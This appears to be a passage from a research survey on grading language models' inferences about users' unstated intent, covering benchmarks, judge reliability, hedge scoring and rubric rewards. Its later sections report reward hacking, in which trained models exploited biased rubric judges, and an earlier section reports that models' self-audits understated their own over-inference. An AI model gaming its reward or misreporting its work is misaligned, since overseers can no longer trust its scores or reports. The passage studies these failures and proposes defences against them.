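Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built MirageBench, a benchmark that grades support separately from truth. It has 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three facts the user has mentioned. For example, one user is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over the coffee. The model then does six tasks for the user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing what the user's home probably looks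 like.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, split each response into claims about the user and gave every claim one of four labels. The shares are averages over 12 models.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | A user who raved about a climbing trip enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
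| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | A software engineer's apartment has a modern design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone adventurous | 31.1% |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims count as over-inference, which averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. The judge chose the label from the three revealed facts alone, and used the full profile only to flag claims that contradicted it. If the engineer's full profile said that the apartment was modern, the claim would still count as a stereotype, because the model hadn't been given that fact.

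The rate of over-inference depended heavily on the task. It was 27.0% for gifts, which a model can choose based on a stated hobby, and 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home. It was also higher for users who fit a stereotype (44.8%) than for those who defied one (37.0%).

These rates probably overstate how often models mislead people. Someone who asks an assistant to describe what it thinks their home looks like has invited a guess. The judge also had to ignore the user's request as evidence, so if a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they were planning a weekend trip still counted as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule but accept that it makes the rates on such tasks an upper bound. A grader of unstated intent should not copy this rule, because a request is often the best evidence of what a person wants.

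### How far to trust the judge and the self-audits

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 89.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.863. On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference, they agreed on 95.0%. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was too lenient. Of the 100 claims in the sample that the judge called reasonable, the person rejected 14 as stereotyped or fabricated. If the judge made this error at the same rate across the whole benchmark, the average rate of over-inference would be about 45%. Because only one person labelled the claims, the check doesn't measure whether two people would agree.

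Sun and colleagues also had each model label the claims in its own responses. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13.0%, although the judge found the most in its responses. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more. This evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval, −0.90 to +0.06, includes zero and several of the models come from the same families.

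Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When one response had an above-average amount of over-inference and the other had less, the model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could use such audits to find suspect answers from one model, but not to decide which of two models invents less.

### Asking for the cue and the contrast

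The simplest way to test whether an inference is supported is to make the model quote its evidence. A program can then check that the quoted words occur in the conversation. The evidence for Lee's reservations is partly something Lee left out, so the model has to quote both Dana's question and Lee's reply and say what is missing.

A quotation can be accurate without supporting the claim based on it. For example, a model could quote "very clear" and claim that such restrained praise shows envy. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the task was to state, from a few supplied documents, the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents gave no such probability and reported no trials on preventing infection. One answer cited this lack of trials and concluded that the probability was 0.0%. It was faithful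 to the documents until the last step, where it treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

A grader can also check an answer by asking why the speaker didn't say something else, which is how PRAGREST trained models to reason. If Lee had liked the whole talk, "It was great" would have been an easy and kinder reply, so praising only the slides suggests that Lee had reservations about the rest. The reply is weaker evidence that Lee was jealous, because plenty of colleagues who aren't jealous would have said the same thing.

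This test is also easy to pass with a good story. Davis made this objection to Grice's derivations, since one can tell a similar story about almost any conclusion. The grader should instead ask how likely the same words would be if the attribution were false. The grader also can't rely on the model's reported confidence to identify a bad explanation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of their quality.

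### Changing the evidence

A tester can also change the conversation and see whether the attribution changes. Suppose a model mentions reservations in 17 of 20 runs on context A. The tester then replaces Dana's question with the narrower one from context B and runs the model 20 more times. If the model still mentions reservations 16 times, the attribution depended little on the question, whereas a drop to one mention would show that the model was using it.

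The tester should also change an irrelevant detail. Arai and Ren point out that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request whether the speakers are indoors or outdoors. Moving Dana's talk from Tuesday to Thursday should not change what Lee meant either. If the model's answer changes, the model is unreliable, even if it passed the other half of the test.

Removing a cue can mislead a grader about both sound and invented inferences. If Lee also sighed before answering, a model might still be right to infer reservations after the question changed. A model that infers jealousy from the word "colleague", which doesn't support it, would stop doing so if Dana called Lee a friend, so its inference would seem to be based on evidence.

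A tester can also add a remark that cancels the implicature, such as "and the argument was even better." A model that still reports reservations about the argument is attributing to Lee something Lee has withdrawn. Sun and colleagues tested models' memory over eight rounds of conversation, with only two users. They found no case in which a model dropped an inference because the user had later contradicted it, although the instructions allowed models to remove entries that a new message contradicted. GPT-5.5, for example, kept a note about one user's "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun."

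Cancellation doesn't work as a test for motives, because a jealous colleague would also deny being jealous. A grader that required models to drop any motive the person denied would train them to believe whatever people say about themselves.

### What competent readers accept

Researchers most often settle what a text implies by asking several people. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) did this in *Entailed Between the Lines* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. The usual labels are entailed, contradicted and neutral, where neutral means that the text doesn't settle the matter. They divided entailment into explicit entailment, which follows from the words and grammar, and implied entailment, which also depends on something else, such as knowledge of the world or of how people talk.

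Their dataset has 10,000 short texts, each with four statements. In one text, Jeanette reluctantly complains to her homeowners' association after failing to resolve a noise problem with a neighbour. The implied statement is that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for disruptive behaviour. The neutral statement is the same except that it mentions parking violations. Gemini Pro wrote most of these neutral statements by making small changes like this one. They are good tests for invention because they sound right but the text doesn't support them.

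Three of the researchers labelled each of 200 statements, and their majority label matched the dataset's on 93.5%. GPT-4, with eight examples in its prompt, labelled 75.3% of all the statements correctly and 64.5% of the implied ones. T5-XXL, a much smaller model, reached 92.4% and 88.5% after training on the dataset. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other kinds of text, because a version trained only on conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on descriptions of social situations.

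The dataset's labels are less suited to grading intent than its examples are. Havaldar and colleagues define an entailed statement as one that is definitely correct given the text. In one conversation, Teresa asks whether Alicia wants to hang out later, and Alicia says she "could do with a stiff drink." The dataset treats this reply as implying that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa. That is the most likely reading, but Alicia could still add that she would rather drink alone. Because the dataset has no label for "probably," a model trained on this item learns to state a likely implicature as a certainty.

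### When readers keep disagreeing

People may also disagree about an inference no matter how many of them a researcher asks. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such disagreement is just carelessness. They asked 50 people to rate how likely one sentence was to be true given another, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true." After removing unreliable answers, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

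If raters agreed on the right answer and differed only by random error, their ratings for a pair should cluster around a single value. For about 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed two sizable clusters, and this pattern also predicted ratings that the researchers had set aside. In one case, raters disagreed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Averaging such ratings gives a value between the two clusters that may represent neither group.

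Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people's ratings varied more when they had more context. The variance was 0.34 for a pair of single words, 0.41 for a pair of sentences, and 0.56 for a full paragraph with a sentence. The researchers suggest that context gives readers more material for guessing what a speaker had in mind, and that readers don't all guess in the same way. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase.

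They recommend testing whether a model can predict the full spread of human judgements instead of the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of readers hear criticism in Lee's reply and 40% don't. A majority vote would reward "Lee is criticizing the talk." The full spread would instead support "many people would hear a criticism in this," which is still a claim about readers rather than about Lee.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces people's disagreement to uncertainty in what a sentence means, vague instructions and the behaviour of annotators. Of these, only uncertain meaning is a reason for a model to call a remark unclear. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that models should identify the kind of ambiguity involved, as well as predict how people will disagree. For Lee's reply, the model would tell Dana that the meaning depends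 on whether Lee thought the question was about the slides.

The wording of the question put to readers also matters. In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) had people rate a model's guesses about how readers would respond to stories on Reddit, including what they would think the author intended. The raters found at least 94% of the guesses plausible. Asking about plausibility made sense for studying how readers respond, but a grader of intent needs a stricter question. Most people would probably agree that a jealous colleague is plausible, so they should be asked whether Lee's reply gives Dana a reason to believe it.

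### Asking the speaker

A speaker's own report is the best evidence of what they meant, which is why Oprea and Magdy had authors label their own sarcasm. It is much weaker evidence of a motive, since people hide their motives and sometimes don't know them. Even an honest report can be unreliable if the speaker gives it after seeing how the hearer reacted. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording the intention before the speaker learns of any misunderstanding.

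Even a speaker's truthful report doesn't settle whether the evidence supported an attribution, because a reasonable inference can be wrong. Many reports together are more useful. If a model assigns each of 100 speakers a 75% chance of having meant more than they said, about 75 of them should confirm it.

### Hedges that have to earn credit

A model can hedge to avoid penalties. "Lee may be jealous" is hard to call false, because almost anyone may be jealous. The grader has to compare the strength of each claim with the evidence, and give no credit for a possibility that was just as likely before Lee spoke.

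The Brier score can be adapted to do this. The grader calculates the penalty for someone who only knew the probability before Lee's reply, and subtracts the model's penalty:

credit = (starting probability − outcome)² − (stated confidence − outcome)²

In the example with equal priors, Lee's reply raised the probability of reservations from 0.5 to 0.75. A model that states 75% scores 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 on average, while one that states 50% scores zero. For jealousy, suppose the starting probability is 5% and the reply doesn't change it. Stating 5% then scores zero, and stating 50% scores about −0.20 on average. A model that states 50% for everything therefore scores zero at best.

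Words such as "probably" need a numerical meaning before a grader can score them this way. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several findings that models' hedges don't reliably reflect their internal confidence. The grader could ask for a percentage or publish a scale on which "probably" means 60–85%. Models also often hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites earlier research finding that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty.

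### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly combine such tests in a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. Avoiding a fault can also be a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models trained on such rewards to answer questions about medicine and science. Both problems they found would also affect a rubric for intent.

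A judge can give credit too easily. At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models check the criteria for which the judge had just started giving credit. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrong credits by cause. In 34.6%, the judge had treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, for example by inferring from context a claim the answer never made. The judge invented content in the answer, much as a model invents intent in a remark. If a rubric asks for the evidence behind an attribution, such a judge may supply the evidence itself and award the point.

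The other problem is the rubric. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. After a model was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, three judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

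The same imbalance would encourage invented intent. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for mentioning Lee's reservations, 1 for mentioning Lee's tact and 1 for not accusing Lee of anything unsupported. "Lee probably has reservations" earns 4 points. "Lee has reservations, was too tactful to say so and is jealous of you" also earns 4, because the point gained for the guess about tact offsets the point lost for the accusation.

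### Who writes the rubric

Many developers have a language model write the rubrics. In the ivermectin example, Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%." That unsupported answer scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no probability scored 36.

Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 tasks that had no supportable answer. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A rubric failed if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims that the evidence didn't support. Between 8% and 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on the model that wrote them. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers checked for unsupported claims. On 45 harder tasks, changing only this check raised the failure rate for one set of rubrics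 from 33.3% to 75.6%.

Each task came with a list of claims the evidence permits and a list of claims it rules out. Rubrics that followed these lists never failed on the harder tasks, partly because the same lists defined failure. A developer could write similar lists for intent. For Lee's reply in context A, "Lee probably has reservations" would be on the permitted list and "Lee is jealous" on the prohibited one.

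Such lists have to rule out overconfidence in both directions. An early version for a question about vitamin D accepted the answer that it does not reduce mortality, although the evidence was too weak to say either way. Qin and colleagues corrected the list so that a confident "no" failed as well. Similarly, "Lee had no reservations" overstates the evidence in context A. Qin and colleagues also wrote 48 answerable tasks, 36 of which look like traps, to catch rubrics that simply reward caution. The equivalent task for intent would contain a hint so clear that a model should state the intent plainly.

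### What judges like

Even with a good rubric, a judge may favour answers for reasons unrelated to how well they are supported. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge to see how quickly a model would exploit them. The biased judge gave a bonus for particular words, a certain format, blessings, or praise of the answer itself. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus.

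In six of eight training runs, the model learned to collect the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On a set of health questions, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no added bias, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

Models discovered a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. The same could happen in training on intent. If most training items contain hints, good answers will often mention feelings and hidden concerns. A judge that favours psychological language would then be easy to exploit, and the model could learn to use that language about everyone.

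Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's, as Park and colleagues did for PRAGREST, is a better test for bias than having the judge grade the same answer again. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same verdict on a criterion 98.3% of the time when it graded an answer repeatedly, but a biased judge can be just as consistent.

Researchers have found some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on exploiting any one of them. A stronger judge rated the model's answers up to 3% higher on one test and up to 7% higher on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes simulating a model that exploits the rubric and repairing the weaknesses before training begins.

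Training with a rubric can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a moderate rubric reward helped a model base its answers on what it heard, but too large a weight reduced accuracy. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model answered 5.8% of physics questions correctly after training on a rubric that included reasoning, compared with 10.7% after training on rewards for format and correct answers alone. When the true intent is known, a developer should therefore keep a reward for identifying it correctly alongside the rubric.

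### A rubric for Lee's reply

The following rubric is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it in training. Before grading, a person writes down the evidence and the reading it best supports. In context A, that reading is that Lee probably has reservations about the rest of the talk. In context B, it is that Lee found the slides readable and meant nothing more. The judge then splits the answer into separate claims and applies these rules:

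- **The supported reading** earns 2 points if the answer states it at the right strength, and 0 if it is much too strong or too weak. Leaving it out loses 1 point.
- **The evidence** earns 1 more point if the answer correctly says what in the exchange supports that reading. An answer can earn this only if it has earned the 2 points.
- **Each unsupported attribution** loses 2 points if the answer presents it as certain or likely, and 1 if it presents it as a possibility. It loses the same number of points if it turns out to be true.

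Here are four answers that a model might give Dana:

1. "Lee liked the slides."
2. "Lee probably has reservations. You asked about the whole talk, and Lee praised only the slides."
3. "Lee thought your argument was weak and kept quiet out of jealousy."
4. "Lee may have reservations, may be jealous, may want a favour, or may just have liked the slides."

| Answer | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
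| 1. Literal | −1 | 2 |
| 2. Supported in context A | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| 3. Accusing | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 − 2 − 2 = −5 |
| 4. Hedging everything | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 0 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |

In context A, the accusing answer gets no credit for noticing a problem, because "thought your argument was weak" is more specific and more certain than the evidence supports. The hedging answer mentions the reservations but gives them no more weight than the favour. In context B, the answer about reservations loses points for the same words that earned it points in context A, and its explanation is also false.

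A model that always gave the literal answer would score a total of 1 point over the two contexts, and one that always reported reservations would score 0. A model that gave answer 2 in context A and answer 1 in context B would score 5. The developer could change the penalties to suit the use, but telling the contexts apart should always earn the highest score.

Later discoveries about Lee would not change these scores. If Lee admitted to being jealous, answer 3 would still score −2 in context A. If Lee sincerely said the argument was excellent, answer 2 would keep its 3 points, because Dana had good reason to suspect otherwise. The developer would record Lee's report separately and use it to check how often inferences marked "probably" were right across many cases.

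The judge could still give credit for a reason that the answer leaves out, a mistake Mahmoud and colleagues often found. Suppose a model writes only, "Lee probably has reservations." In context A, that should earn 2 points because it gives no reason, but a judge that can see Dana's question might fill in the reason and award the third point. To prevent this, the developer can require the judge to quote the sentence in the answer that gives the reason, and have a program confirm that the sentence is there.
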